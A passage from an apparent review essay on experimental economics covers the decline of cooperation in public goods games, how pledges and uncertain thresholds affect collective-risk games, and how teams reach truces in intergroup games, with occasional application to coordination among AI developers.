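| 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Contributions collapse even in the group without a free-rider. They fall faster in this example than in real games, where players revise their expectations more slowly. If everyone matched about 94 per cent of the previous round's average, contributions would fall from 49 to 27 per cent over ten rounds, as they do in Burton-Chellew and West's figures.

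Suppose all four players talk and then give 20 tokens in the first round, but still match only 80 per cent afterwards. By round four they are back to about 10 tokens, so doubling the opening contribution has delayed the decline by three rounds. This suggests that to prevent the decline, talk would have to get players to match each other fully and free-riders to contribute, or the group would have to talk again.

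Some people respond to others' contributions in a way that makes a high level of cooperation especially hard to keep up. In *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026) report that about one participant in ten gives more as the others give more, but only until the others give around half, and then gives less. These partial exploiters sometimes helped cooperation in the simulations. When a project produced little until about half the possible effort had gone in, they and unconditional cooperators together kept out defectors in medium-sized groups where defectors would otherwise have taken over.

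*The stability of conditional cooperation* argues that changes in people's beliefs about each other cannot explain all of the decline in cooperation. If so, reassuring players that others will contribute may not be enough to sustain it, because the players' own willingness to match contributions may also be weakening.

### Learning that giving costs money

Burton-Chellew and West argue that many players begin confused about what pays best, then learn from their own earnings to give less. They reject the idea that players start out generous and become disappointed.

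Such learning can be slow because a player's earnings also depend on what the others give, which can hide the cost of her own giving. In the four-player game from the earlier table, a player who keeps her tokens while one of the others gives 20 earns 28. If she gives 20 in the next round and all three of the others do too, she earns 32 and may conclude that giving raises her earnings. She would have earned 44 in that round by keeping her tokens.

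Burton-Chellew and West measured how much of the possible variation in a player's earnings she controls herself. With a return per token r and N players, her share is

(1 − r) / [(1 − r) + r(N − 1)].

The numerator is the most she can lose by giving her own tokens, as a share of what she has, and r(N − 1) is the most she can gain from the others. In the four-player game her share is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or a third. Her share falls as the group or the return grows, which makes learning from earnings harder.

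In one experiment, 216 people played a public goods game without knowing it. In each of 16 rounds, they put coins into a virtual "black box" and saw what came out. The output depended on what other participants put in, but the instructions mentioned only a fixed component and a chance component, so the players could not have been trying to help anyone.

| Group size | Return per token | Share of earnings range a player controls | What happened to contributions |
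| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.4 | 43 per cent | Fell from 46 to 15 per cent |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12 per cent | Ended just over 50 per cent |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11 per cent | Ended just over 50 per cent |

In the group where learning was easiest, contributions fell by about two points a round, close to the average fall in ordinary games. This shows that trial and error can produce such a fall, but it doesn't show that it does so when people know they are playing with others. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports that people also learned in groups of 12 and with a return of 0.8, so these conditions may slow learning without preventing it.

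The 237 ordinary games fitted the prediction. Contributions fell faster where players controlled more of their own earnings, but this control mattered less when players could see what the others in their group earned. Contributions also generally fell faster when players could see those earnings. Burton-Chellew and West argue that people who understood the game would not need this information, though seeing a free-rider's earnings might also make a conditional cooperator angrier.

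Ten other games had a return above 1, so giving everything was best for both the player and the group. Players gave only 66 per cent on average in the first round. Confusion explains why someone would hold back in these games, but selfishness and kindness do not.

Burton-Chellew and West's account predicted the rate of decline better than several models of fairness and generosity did. The comparison assumes that the mix of conditional cooperators and free-riders does not depend on group size or the return. If a higher return made more people willing to match others' contributions, contributions would fall more slowly for a reason unrelated to confusion. The games also came from many laboratories, and the analysis used group averages instead of individual choices.

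Experiments on individual choices disagree about why cooperation declines. *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* compared several rules players might be following and found that trying to raise one's own income best explained their behaviour. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* separated information about payoffs from information about other people's contributions and found that contributions fell most with information about payoffs. But *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared an ordinary game with one in which players had limited information, and concluded that simple learning could not produce the pattern usually attributed to conditional cooperators.

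### Whether players understand the game

This dispute depends partly on how many players are confused, and estimates have ranged from about half to fewer than one in twenty. In 2024, Wang and colleagues made participants answer a quiz correctly before they could play. They then asked how much a player should give to maximize her own earnings if the others gave 30 units in total. By this measure, 2.5 to 4 per cent misunderstood the game.

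Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, objected that the participants had also answered a harder question, whether the amount that earns a player the most depends on what the others give. It does not, but 74 per cent got this wrong in one of the two experiments. Some may have thought that the others would see their choice and respond to it within the same round. The same participants also gave more when computers gave more, although a computer gains nothing from a person's generosity. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, added that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with fewer quiz questions, so could not show that better instructions had reduced confusion.

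If confusion were the main reason people give, telling them which choice pays best should make them give less. Other researchers told some participants which choices would maximise their own income and which would maximise the group's. This made no statistically significant difference to how much they gave in a repeated game.

The Namibian villagers understood the game better after discussing it, yet they gave more. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that players are purely selfish and give less as they learn the game. Confusion may well account for some of what silent players give in the first round, but it doesn't easily explain why talking increases giving so much.

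### Starting again

In *Why Free Ride?* (1988), James Andreoni tested whether contributions fall because participants learn that giving lowers their earnings. After a ten-round game had ended, he unexpectedly asked them to play again. If learning explained the decline, contributions should have stayed low, but they jumped. The increase lasted longer in groups that had stayed together than in groups he had reshuffled after every round.

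Contributions also jumped after a restart when players knew that their partners were computers programmed to copy human decisions. People who had stayed together might have seen the new game as a chance to forgive each other, or to encourage the others by giving first. But nobody can win a computer's trust this way, so some players may have thought that a new game might work differently.

Outside the laboratory, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, studied 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone over five years. Each group, typically of five people, shared a loan and repaid it monthly. If a group did not repay in full, all its members lost access to future loans. Each member therefore wanted the group to repay but preferred that the others contribute more.

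Among groups that received another loan, the share of the scheduled payment that arrived within 30 days fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month during a loan. It rose by 4.2 points at the start of the next loan, although the members were mostly the same. The increase was larger with each new loan, but the share then fell faster. Even the 197 groups that received five loans showed the same decline and recovery.

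Learning the rules does not easily explain this, because cooperation recovered repeatedly among people who had known the rules for years. A known endpoint does not explain it either, because there was no fixed last loan. In interviews, members described each other as becoming "relaxed" and "tired of paying". In 91 per cent of the groups covered by the interviews, at least one member had at some point left others to pay part of her share. Sabin and colleagues conclude that motivation wears off and that a new loan restores it for a while.

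A new loan also brings in money, however, and before paying it out, staff remind the group that its members are responsible for each other. To partly account for the extra money, Sabin and colleagues also measured how soon a group paid anything at all, which depends less on how much cash it has. Groups paid sooner at restarts by this measure too. But every group that received a loan also got the reminder, so they could not tell how much of the recovery was due to the reminder.

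These borrowers, neighbours with businesses to run, could talk whenever they liked, and some regularly urged each other to keep paying, but this kind of talk did not stop the decline. This matters for agreements that last years, because laboratory conversations usually take place minutes before the choices they affect. Brandts, Rott and Solà (2015), in *Not just like starting over*, suggest that other landmarks, such as the start of a new season, may also give people a sense of beginning again. If so, parties to a long agreement might benefit from renewing it on a fixed date, though the Sierra Leone results suggest that the benefit may fade sooner each time.

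### High and low contributors in Honduras

Average cooperation can fall steadily while individuals follow very different paths. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, ran a public goods game with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages. Players formed anonymous groups of five and could not talk. In each of ten rounds, they had 12 lempiras to keep or contribute, and each lempira contributed returned 0.4 to every group member. They did not know how many rounds they would play. Players earned between 98 and 290 lempiras in total, compared with a typical daily income of about 50.

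Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, or by roughly one percentage point of players' endowment per round, which is slower than the usual 2.4 points. The larger stakes, the unknown end point or players coming from the same village might explain the difference, but the experiment did not vary any of them.

Papamichalis and colleagues classed players as high if they gave at least the first-round average and low if they gave less. Of the 1,527 who started high, 1,055 were also high in the last round. Of the 1,064 who started low, only 195 ended high. The number who gave nothing rose from 165 in the first round to 224 in the last, while the number who gave everything hardly changed. Early differences therefore mostly lasted, and players who started high were more likely to end low than those who started low were to end high.

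The title refers to diverging groups, but the analysis of high and low paths concerns individual players and whole villages. Villages usually ended with high contributions if more than about 60 per cent of their players had started by contributing more than 5.75 lempiras. Papamichalis and colleagues interpret this as a critical mass beyond which cooperation sustains itself. However, each village contained several separate groups that could not see each other's choices, so its players may instead have shared a tendency to give a lot or a little.

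The direction of change in contributions also fits poorly with a tipping point. If there were one, players above it should give more over time and players below it should give less. Instead, players who gave less than 5.75 lempiras tended to give more in the next round, and those who gave more than that tended to give less.

It is also unclear whether players followed their groups. In one statistical model, what the others had given in the previous round had no clear effect on a player's contribution. Another model, which used contributions from two rounds earlier to try to isolate cause and effect, suggested that players matched changes in the others' giving almost one for one. The experiment gives good evidence that people who give little at first tend to keep giving little, but weaker evidence that their groups cause this.

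### Games with a known end and games without one

Selfish players who know which round is last should defect from the beginning, by the backward induction described earlier. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel examined how far real players follow this reasoning. They combined data from earlier experiments with a new one in which participants played the whole repeated game many times. With experience, participants came to cooperate until a particular round and then defect, and cooperation began to break down in earlier rounds as they played more games.

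The dollar version of the prisoner's dilemma shows why this can take a long time. Suppose Ben plans to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, but will retaliate if Anna defects first. Anna does best by defecting in round nine, because she earns 5 dollars in that round instead of 3 and still earns 1 in round ten. If she defects in round eight, Ben retaliates in round nine, and she earns 2 dollars less than if she had waited. Each player therefore wants to defect just before the other rather than at the start, so cooperation breaks down gradually from the last round backward.

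Players learn this only by playing many games through to the end. Companies or governments that face a situation once may therefore cooperate for longer than practised laboratory players, unless they work this out by reasoning alone. Embrey and colleagues found that early cooperation depended on the payoffs and the length of the game, largely because these determine how risky it is to cooperate with someone who may not.

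In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette (2018) pooled experiments on games without a known last round. Cooperation was more common when it could be an equilibrium, but it became very common only when cooperating was the better choice even for players who considerably doubted that the others would cooperate.

Cooperation may even improve near the end of an interaction if something valuable follows. The borrowers in Sierra Leone often paid more reliably in the last months of a loan, probably because they had to finish repaying it to get another.

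### When a real case would resemble these games

The matching explanation applies most directly where parties contribute in small steps, see roughly what the others have done, and can easily cut back a little, as when companies each spend slightly less on safety than their competitors did last year. It applies less to one-time decisions that are hard to reverse, such as dismantling a facility.

Parties who know their own costs from the start have less to learn by trial and error. A company does not need ten rounds to discover that delaying a product loses sales. It may therefore begin with a contribution closer to what laboratory players give at the end, in which case their usual opening level of about half would overestimate its initial cooperation.

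Motivation can wear off even among people who understand the rules, depend on each other and talk regularly, as the borrowers did. This is most likely when the duty is a routine burden and the reward for meeting it comes later. A party that expects the relationship to end soon has another reason to stop contributing, and the others may stop too if they suspect it expects this, even if it is wrong about the ending.

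## Games in which a group must avert a shared loss

Players in a collective-risk game are in much the same position as the borrowers in Sierra Leone, because if the group falls short of its target, its members are likely to lose what they have kept.

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced the game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, using groups of six people who could not talk. Each player had 40 euros and, in each of ten rounds, paid 0, 2 or 4 euros into a shared account. The group had to collect 120 euros, half of its money. If it fell short, the players had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance, depending on the condition, of losing everything they had kept.

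| Risk of loss if the group falls short | Expected earnings if everyone gives 20 | Expected earnings if everyone gives nothing | Groups that reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 per cent | 20 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 per cent | 20 | 20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 per cent | 20 | 36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10 per cent, players who reached the target would have been poorer on average, so missing it was not a failure of cooperation. At 50 per cent, a player who cared only about average earnings had no reason to prefer either outcome. Reaching the target clearly raised average earnings only when the risk was 90 per cent. Half of the groups facing that risk succeeded and the others narrowly failed. Players in the groups that failed gave up almost half their money and then probably lost the rest. They all knew the risk and the exact amount needed to avoid it, but they could not arrange who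 would give what.

### Pledges between rich and poor players

Pledges give players a way to arrange this. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues had 240 students in Magdeburg play the same game with a 50 per cent risk. A computer made everyone's choices in the first three rounds. In equal groups, it contributed 2 euros a round for each player. In unequal groups, it contributed 4 euros a round for three players, leaving them with 28 euros each, and nothing for the other three, who still had 40. In half of the groups, players then announced how much they intended to give, and did so again after round seven. Neither announcement was binding.

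| | Without pledges | With pledges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 succeeded | 7 of 10 succeeded |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 succeeded | 6 of 10 succeeded |

Even without pledges, the equal groups did better than Milinski's groups at the same level of risk, probably because of the forced start. By round four, each player had paid 6 euros and had 34 left. She would keep 17 euros on average if nobody gave any more, but 20 if everyone gave 2 euros a round, so continuing was worth slightly more than giving up.

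In Tavoni and colleagues' study, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 succeeded without them. The paper describes the effect of pledges as dramatic, but if pledges made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance about one time in nine, so the evidence is promising but not strong.

Most players did what they had announced. For the last three rounds, equal groups pledged an average total of 29.6 euros and gave 30, while unequal groups pledged 32.6 and gave 31.8. Players who fell further short of their pledges were less likely to be in successful groups, partly because every euro a player held back left her group further from the target.

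In the unequal groups, the poorer players had nothing to gain from an equal split of the remaining cost. If everyone gave 2 euros in each of the last seven rounds, a poorer player would end with 14 euros, the same as she could expect if everyone stopped giving. A richer player would end with 26 instead of an expected 20. In the groups that succeeded, the richer players gave more in these rounds, so that rich and poor each paid about 20 euros in total. In the groups that failed, the rich paid 12.83 on average and the poor 18.17.

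Rich players also gave more in successful groups in round four, the first they controlled: 3.17 euros, compared with 2.06 in failing groups. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early action by the rich was decisive. This is plausible, but the experiment did not assign rich players to act early or late, so groups whose rich players gave more early may have differed in other ways too. Ninety per cent of poor players thought the rich should contribute more, compared with only 62 per cent of rich players.

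### Messages about mood and expectations

Less specific messages may also help players. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020) ran a similar game with 351 students in Kunming, China. The risk was again 50 per cent and the target was 20 units of money per player. Between rounds, players in some groups answered up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether they thought the group would reach the target and whether they wanted it to invest more. Everyone then saw how the majority had answered.

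| Group size | Success without messages | Success with messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Just over 50 per cent | Over 90 per cent |
| 7 | Over 30 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 11 | About 10 per cent | About 20 per cent |

Players could not use the messages to make a promise or even name an amount. Without messages, an early shortfall usually grew, as if players had given up. With messages, players responded to a shortfall by giving more, and even the groups that failed came close. Wang and colleagues found that free-riders ignored the messages, but more cooperative players kept giving when they could see that others were still hopeful. Two smaller replications, one in northern China and one with people from 33 countries, had similar results.

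Some of the improvement may have come from being asked the questions, since the groups without messages never saw them. Wang and colleagues argue that merely thinking about the questions could not have had this effect, but their main comparison does not test that. They also suggest that unwarranted fear helped, because 61 per cent of answers to whether the group could lose everything were "yes", although the risk was 50 per cent. But "yes" was the correct answer, since a group that missed the target could lose everything.

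Messages raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points in the smallest groups and about 10 in the largest. But Balliet's meta-analysis found that talk worked better in larger groups. The two results may be compatible, because Balliet averaged how much people cooperated, and eleven people can all give much more and still miss a target.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

All of these players knew how much their group had to give. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know the amount. In Magdeburg, 400 students in groups of ten played five practice rounds with changing partners, then one round for money. The instructions did not mention the climate.

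Each player had 11 euros to spend on poker chips and another 20 euros that she could not spend. She could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing 1 euro each. Every chip contributed earned every player 5 cents, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost 15 euros. Each player ended with 32.50 euros if everyone gave 15 chips and 16 euros if nobody gave any.

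Before choosing, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of her own. Everyone saw all the proposals and pledges and knew that they were not binding. In some groups, a computerized wheel picked the size of the loss at the end, between 10 and 20 euros. In others, the wheel picked the threshold, between 100 and 200 chips, and in a fourth condition it picked both.

| What players did not know | Average proposal for the group | Average pledge per player | Average contribution per player | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Result |
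| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 152 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 98 per cent | 8 of 10 groups averted the loss |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 98 per cent | 10 of 10 groups averted the loss |
| Threshold | 166 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 18 per cent | Loss certain in 9 groups, 93 per cent likely in 1 |
| Threshold and size of the loss | 167 | 15.5 | 8.0 | 25 per cent | Loss certain in 7 groups, 80 to 91 per cent likely in 3 |

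When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups averted the loss. In each of the two that failed, a single player gave far less than she had pledged, so an agreement can fail even when nearly everyone keeps it. When players did not know the threshold, 16 of 20 groups gave too little to have any chance of averting the loss. The other four had a chance but lost on the spin of a wheel.

The reason is how much one more chip is worth to its buyer. If the threshold is 150 and the group has 149 chips, the next one saves its buyer 15 euros. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip after the hundredth reduces the risk of the loss by one percentage point. The chip is then worth 20 cents to its buyer, 15 from the lower risk and the usual 5. It is worth the same to each of the other nine players, so the group gains 2 euros. An expensive chip costs 1 euro, so the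 group does best by buying every chip, but no selfish player has a reason to buy an expensive one.

Suppose the other nine players give all 20 of their chips. If Anna does the same, the group is certain to avoid the loss and she ends with 30 euros. If she gives only her ten cheap chips, the total is 190 and the risk of the loss is 10 per cent, but she can expect to end with 38 euros. The others can make the same calculation. If all ten players give only their cheap chips, the total is 100 and the loss is certain. Each player would then save 50 cents by giving nothing, so in the only equilibrium nobody gives anything. In practice, 36 per cent of players gave exactly ten chips, perhaps because partial cooperation cost so little.

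Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not create this problem. With a known threshold, Anna's 15 chips cost her 6 euros and earned her 75 cents, a net cost of 5.25 euros. If the others gave their chips and she did not, the group would miss the threshold and she could expect to lose at least 10 euros, so she did better by giving. When the threshold was uncertain, however, holding back a chip made the loss only slightly more likely.

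Doubts about the size of a danger can still matter. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the average loss at 15 euros in every condition, which was always worth avoiding. A player who thought the loss would be 3 euros would rather have risked it, like Milinski's groups with a 10 per cent risk. AI developers may therefore be able to cooperate while disagreeing about how bad a catastrophe would be, if they all think it well worth avoiding. Not knowing how much caution would be enough may be a greater obstacle.

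Players also used their proposals and pledges differently when they did not know the threshold. When they knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, 83 per cent proposed 150 chips. With an uncertain threshold, 29 per cent proposed 200, the best total for the group. Others said in a questionnaire that a lower figure seemed more credible and so more likely to persuade people to contribute. A pledge of 15 is self-committing in Farrell and Rabin's sense when the threshold is 150, because a player whose partners believe it and give their own shares does best by keeping it. With an uncertain threshold, a player does best by making a generous pledge and then breaking it.

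Because every group exchanged proposals and pledges, the experiment does not show how much these helped. Players could send only numbers, and earlier experiments suggest that numbers alone help much less than conversation. Ten people who could talk freely for a few minutes might have done better with an uncertain threshold. The players were also students deciding for themselves, not representatives who must answer to others at home.

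### An uncertain threshold compared with none

An uncertain threshold may still draw larger contributions than no threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, added groups that earned 5 cents per chip but faced no sudden loss. These groups gave 49 chips on average, compared with 77 when a threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, and 151 when it was exactly 150. A selfish player should give nothing with no threshold or an uncertain one, but people gave more when they had more to lose together. The extra 28 chips didn't prevent the loss, which was certain for any total below 100.

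Without a threshold, players pledged 11 chips on average, and 33 per cent kept their pledges by giving at least that much. With an uncertain threshold, the average pledge rose to 16 chips, but only 18 per cent of players kept their pledges. A larger danger led people to promise more and to break more promises. In both conditions, the size of a player's pledge was almost unrelated to what the player gave, but when the threshold was known, players who pledged more tended to give more. The results for known and uncertain thresholds match those from 2012 and probably come from the same groups, so they are not a separate confirmation.

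### How precisely players must know the threshold

If players' uncertainty about the threshold shrinks, cooperation should become possible at some point. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated where that point lies and tested the prediction. They kept the average threshold at 150 chips and the loss at 15 euros.

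Suppose the others give enough for the group to reach the top of the range, and Anna is deciding whether to give her last expensive chip. It costs 1 euro and earns her 5 cents, so keeping it saves her 95 cents. If the range is w chips wide, keeping it raises the risk of the loss by 1/w, which costs her 15/w euros on average. She should give the chip if

15/w ≥ 0.95, or w ≤ 15.8.

The game is therefore a coordination game when the range is 145 to 155 and a social dilemma when it is 140 to 160.

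| Threshold | Worth of an expensive chip to its buyer, in euros | Result | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 groups averted the loss | 98 per cent |
| 145 to 155 | 1.55 | 4 of 10 were certain to avert it, and the rest had at least a 30 per cent chance | 80 per cent |
| 140 to 160 | 0.80 | No group averted it | 55 per cent |
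| 135 to 165 | 0.55 | No group averted it | 46 per cent |
| 100 to 200 | 0.20 | One group reduced the risk by 7 per cent | 18 per cent |

The results changed abruptly where Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted, but the share of players who kept their pledges fell more gradually. Players trusted each other somewhat less at each step, and a small loss of trust was enough to leave a group below the bottom of its range, where its chips gave it no protection.

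The dividing line depends on what is at stake, so these figures do not show how precise a scientific forecast would have to be in any real case. If each player stood to lose 150 euros instead of 15 and the chips cost the same, the line would be at a width of about 158 chips. Even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200, an expensive chip would be worth 1.55 to its buyer, and giving all 20 chips would be an equilibrium. Giving nothing would also be an equilibrium, so players would still have to trust each other. Companies or governments that consider a catastrophe far worse than what they give up by being cautious might therefore cooperate despite a vague threshold. But the experiments on uncertain thresholds described here used modest losses, and a party that gives the catastrophe little weight would still face a dilemma.

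### Warnings that arrive during the game

In these experiments, players knew from the start how uncertain the threshold was. Outside the laboratory, people may learn more about a threshold as they approach it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) simulated this learning with 240 people from the campus of the University of Western Australia.

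Groups of six played ten rounds. Each player started with 40 dollars and paid 0, 2 or 4 dollars a round. If a group's total payments fell short of a threshold, its players lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Players exchanged proposals and pledges before rounds one and six. Some groups knew that the threshold was 120 dollars, and the others knew only that it was between 0 and 240. Before round six, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected message that narrowed the range.

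| Threshold | Average total given, in dollars | Average chance of averting the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120, known from the start | 119 | 90 per cent |
| 0 to 240 throughout | 101 | 42 per cent |
| 0 to 240, then 84 to 156 | 109 | 38 per cent |
| 0 to 240, then 108 to 132 | 124 | 61 per cent |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of averting the loss rose from 42 to 61 per cent, but this increase was not statistically significant with ten groups per condition. After the wide warning, groups gave slightly more but were no safer, because the warning ruled out the low thresholds they had been hoping for. A total of 109 dollars gives a 46 per cent chance of averting the loss if the threshold can be anywhere from 0 to 240, but only 35 per cent if it lies between 84 and 156.

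Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the threshold is a serious obstacle to collective action, but their groups coped with it much better than those in Magdeburg. They calculate that when the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 240 dollars, selfish players would give only 11 dollars in total, while a group that wanted to maximize its joint earnings would give 107 and have a 44 per cent chance of averting the loss. The actual groups gave 101 and had a 42 per cent chance, so they cooperated about as well as they could. Most of the difference between 42 and 90 per cent arose because groups had to give more to be safe when nobody knew how much was enough.

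Their players could also watch and respond to each other over ten rounds, which may have made free-riding less tempting. The range of possible thresholds matters too, since every dollar reduced the risk in the Australian game, whereas the first 100 chips in Magdeburg did not. If early steps towards safety bring some protection, parties may keep taking them even when the threshold is vague.

After the narrow warning, a group could rule out the loss by giving 132 dollars in total, or 22 per player. Only two of ten groups gave that much. Most aimed for about 120, the middle of the range, which left them with an even chance of the loss. The average of 124 is almost exactly what Hurlstone and colleagues predicted for selfish players. The warning was also less precise than the narrowest one in Magdeburg. It placed the threshold within 10 per cent of its average value, while Magdeburg's range of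 145 to 155 placed it within about 3 per cent.

Experiments that tell players the probability of each possible threshold simplify real dangers, for which nobody knows those probabilities. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds*, compared groups that knew these probabilities with groups that did not. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, who copied two of its conditions, every group averted the loss when it knew the threshold, and the average chance of averting it was about 42 per cent when players knew only the probabilities. Dannenberg and colleagues reported that uncertainty did the most harm when players did not know the probabilities either. People who argue about the dangers of AI are closer to the position of those players, since each can choose probabilities that make their preferred level of caution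 look sufficient.

People can also learn from a warning that the threshold is closer than they thought. This might make them feel more urgency, or it might make them give up because the target now looks out of reach. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) study this case in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*.

Nearer targets may help groups that would otherwise delay acting. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a later experiment by Milinski's team in which groups had to reach one threshold halfway through the game and another at the end. The intermediate threshold modestly raised the groups' chance of reaching the final one.

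Warnings also have a practical weakness, because the surest way to find a threshold is to approach it, and by then it may be too late to stop. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore suggest that countries add penalties of their own rather than rely on fear of the threshold. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade in the chemicals it controls with countries that have not joined. A country that loses more from these restrictions than it gains by free-riding does best by joining as long as the others join, just as a player does best by giving 15 chips when the threshold is known. This explanation of the treaty's success is an interpretation, and none of these experiments tested such penalties.

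## Games between groups, with talk inside and across them

In the collective-risk games, a contribution helped every player. But companies and states are also rivals, and what people do for their own side can harm the other side. Dawes gave the example of a battle, in which each soldier is safer taking no chances, whatever his comrades do, but if none of them takes any, their side is slaughtered. The two armies together would lose least if nobody fought.

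The intergroup prisoner's dilemma turns this into a game for money. Suppose two teams of three play. Each player starts with 2 points, which she can keep or give to her team's effort. She also earns 3 points, plus 1 for every giver on her own team and minus 1 for every giver on the other team. The table shows what each member of a team earns.

| | Nobody on the other team gives | Everyone on the other team gives |
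| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody on your team gives | 5 | 2 |
| Everyone on your team gives | 6 | 3 |

Each team does better if all its members give, whatever the other team does. But if both teams give, their efforts cancel out, and everyone earns 3 points instead of the 5 they would earn if no one gave. The two teams are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma with each other.

The members of each team also face a dilemma. A player who gives 2 points gets 1 back, each of her two teammates gains 1, and each of her three rivals loses 1. Together, the six players lose 2 points, the full amount she gave.

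A player who keeps her points free-rides on her team but also spares the other team, and her choice alone does not show which she intended. Bornstein (2002), in *Intergroup Conflict*, classifies games between teams by how the interests of the individual, the team and all the players together conflict. In this game, keeping her points benefits her and the players as a whole but hurts her team. A decline in contributions, which counts as a failure in the linear public goods game, therefore raises the players' total earnings here.

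Giving also declines in games between groups when nobody can talk. Bornstein, Winter and Goren (1996), in *Experimental study of repeated team-games*, compared the team game with a one-group version that had the same structure. People gave more at first when there was a rival team, but giving fell over 40 rounds and the difference disappeared.

### Talk inside each team

Talk within a team helps it overcome free-riding. *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation* (Goren and Bornstein, 2000) cites several single-round experiments in which discussion greatly increased giving, including Bornstein, Rapoport, Kerpel and Katz (1989) and Bornstein (1992).

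A team that can talk may still choose badly. Rapoport and Bornstein (1989), in *Solving Public Good Problems in Competition Between Equal and Unequal Size Groups*, had 48 groups compete once for an all-or-nothing good. After discussion, each group acted like a single cautious player, choosing the number of contributors that made its worst possible result as good as possible. They found that this rule does not always earn a group the most or even lead its members to contribute more. In the example above, a cautious team has everyone give, because its members then earn at least 3 points each, but might earn only 2 if they all kept.

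In a repeated game, a team can also use talk to plan a truce. Goren and Bornstein tested whether teams would do this in an experiment with 120 students in Jerusalem. As in the example, players earned 5 points a round if nobody gave and 3 if everyone did. In each session, two teams of three sat in separate rooms and played 60 rounds without knowing the number in advance. After each round, they learned how many players on each team had given. In ten of the twenty sessions, teammates could talk to one another for six minutes before the first round and for one or two minutes before each later round. The two teams could never talk to each other.

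Players gave 63 per cent of the time when they could talk to their teammates and 25 per cent when they could not. With the payoffs in the table, this increase would reduce average earnings from 4.5 points a round to about 3.7, though in a game with one group it would count as a success for talk.

This average combines very different sessions. Goren and Bornstein sorted the ten sessions with talk by players' earnings in the last 30 rounds, on a scale from 0 (everyone always gave) to 100 (nobody ever gave).

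| How the session developed | Number of sessions | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both teams stopped giving | 4 | 100, 100, 100 and 85 |
| Some giving throughout | 3 | 32, 28 and 26 |
| Nearly everyone gave | 3 | 11, 4 and 0 |

Three pairs of teams therefore kept a perfect truce for the whole second half of the game, and a fourth came close. The ten sessions average 49. In the silent sessions, members gave 25 per cent of the time, which works out at about 75 over the whole game and probably more in the second half, since giving fell over time. Talk led to both the best and the worst results, but the silent teams did better on average simply because their members were acting in their own interest.

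### How teams reached a truce without talking to each other

In the four peaceful sessions, teams followed a strict form of tit-for-tat. Only 4 per cent of players gave after a round in which nobody on the other team had given, but 86 per cent gave if at least one rival had. In the other six sessions, more than 80 per cent gave even when the rivals had given nothing in the previous round.

One team had to move first, and its signal had to be unmistakable. Signals worked when a team went from three givers to none in a single round, and often stayed at none for at least one more. Smaller reductions mostly failed. In one session, a team went from three givers to one and the other team did the same. This lasted for some time, until one team gave more, the other followed at once, and the game ended with everyone giving.

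A small reduction in contributions is hard to interpret because, when only two of three rivals contribute, the third may be offering peace or free-riding. If she is free-riding, the other team's best reply is to press its advantage. Goren and Bornstein infer that a team must be united before it can make peace, because its rivals will hold back only if they think it could retaliate. In the peaceful sessions, nobody voiced any fear that a teammate would break an agreement. Such remarks were most common in the intermediate sessions, but 42 of them came from one team.

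Two coders also counted what players said in the first 30 rounds. In the peaceful sessions, teams remarked an average of 3.4 times that the other side had probably worked out that both would gain if nobody gave. The average was 1.8 in the intermediate sessions and 0.8 in the most competitive ones. Hostile remarks about the other team were about as common in all three types of session. The peaceful teams therefore differed in believing that their rivals understood the situation. This is similar to the stag hunt, where common knowledge helped players.

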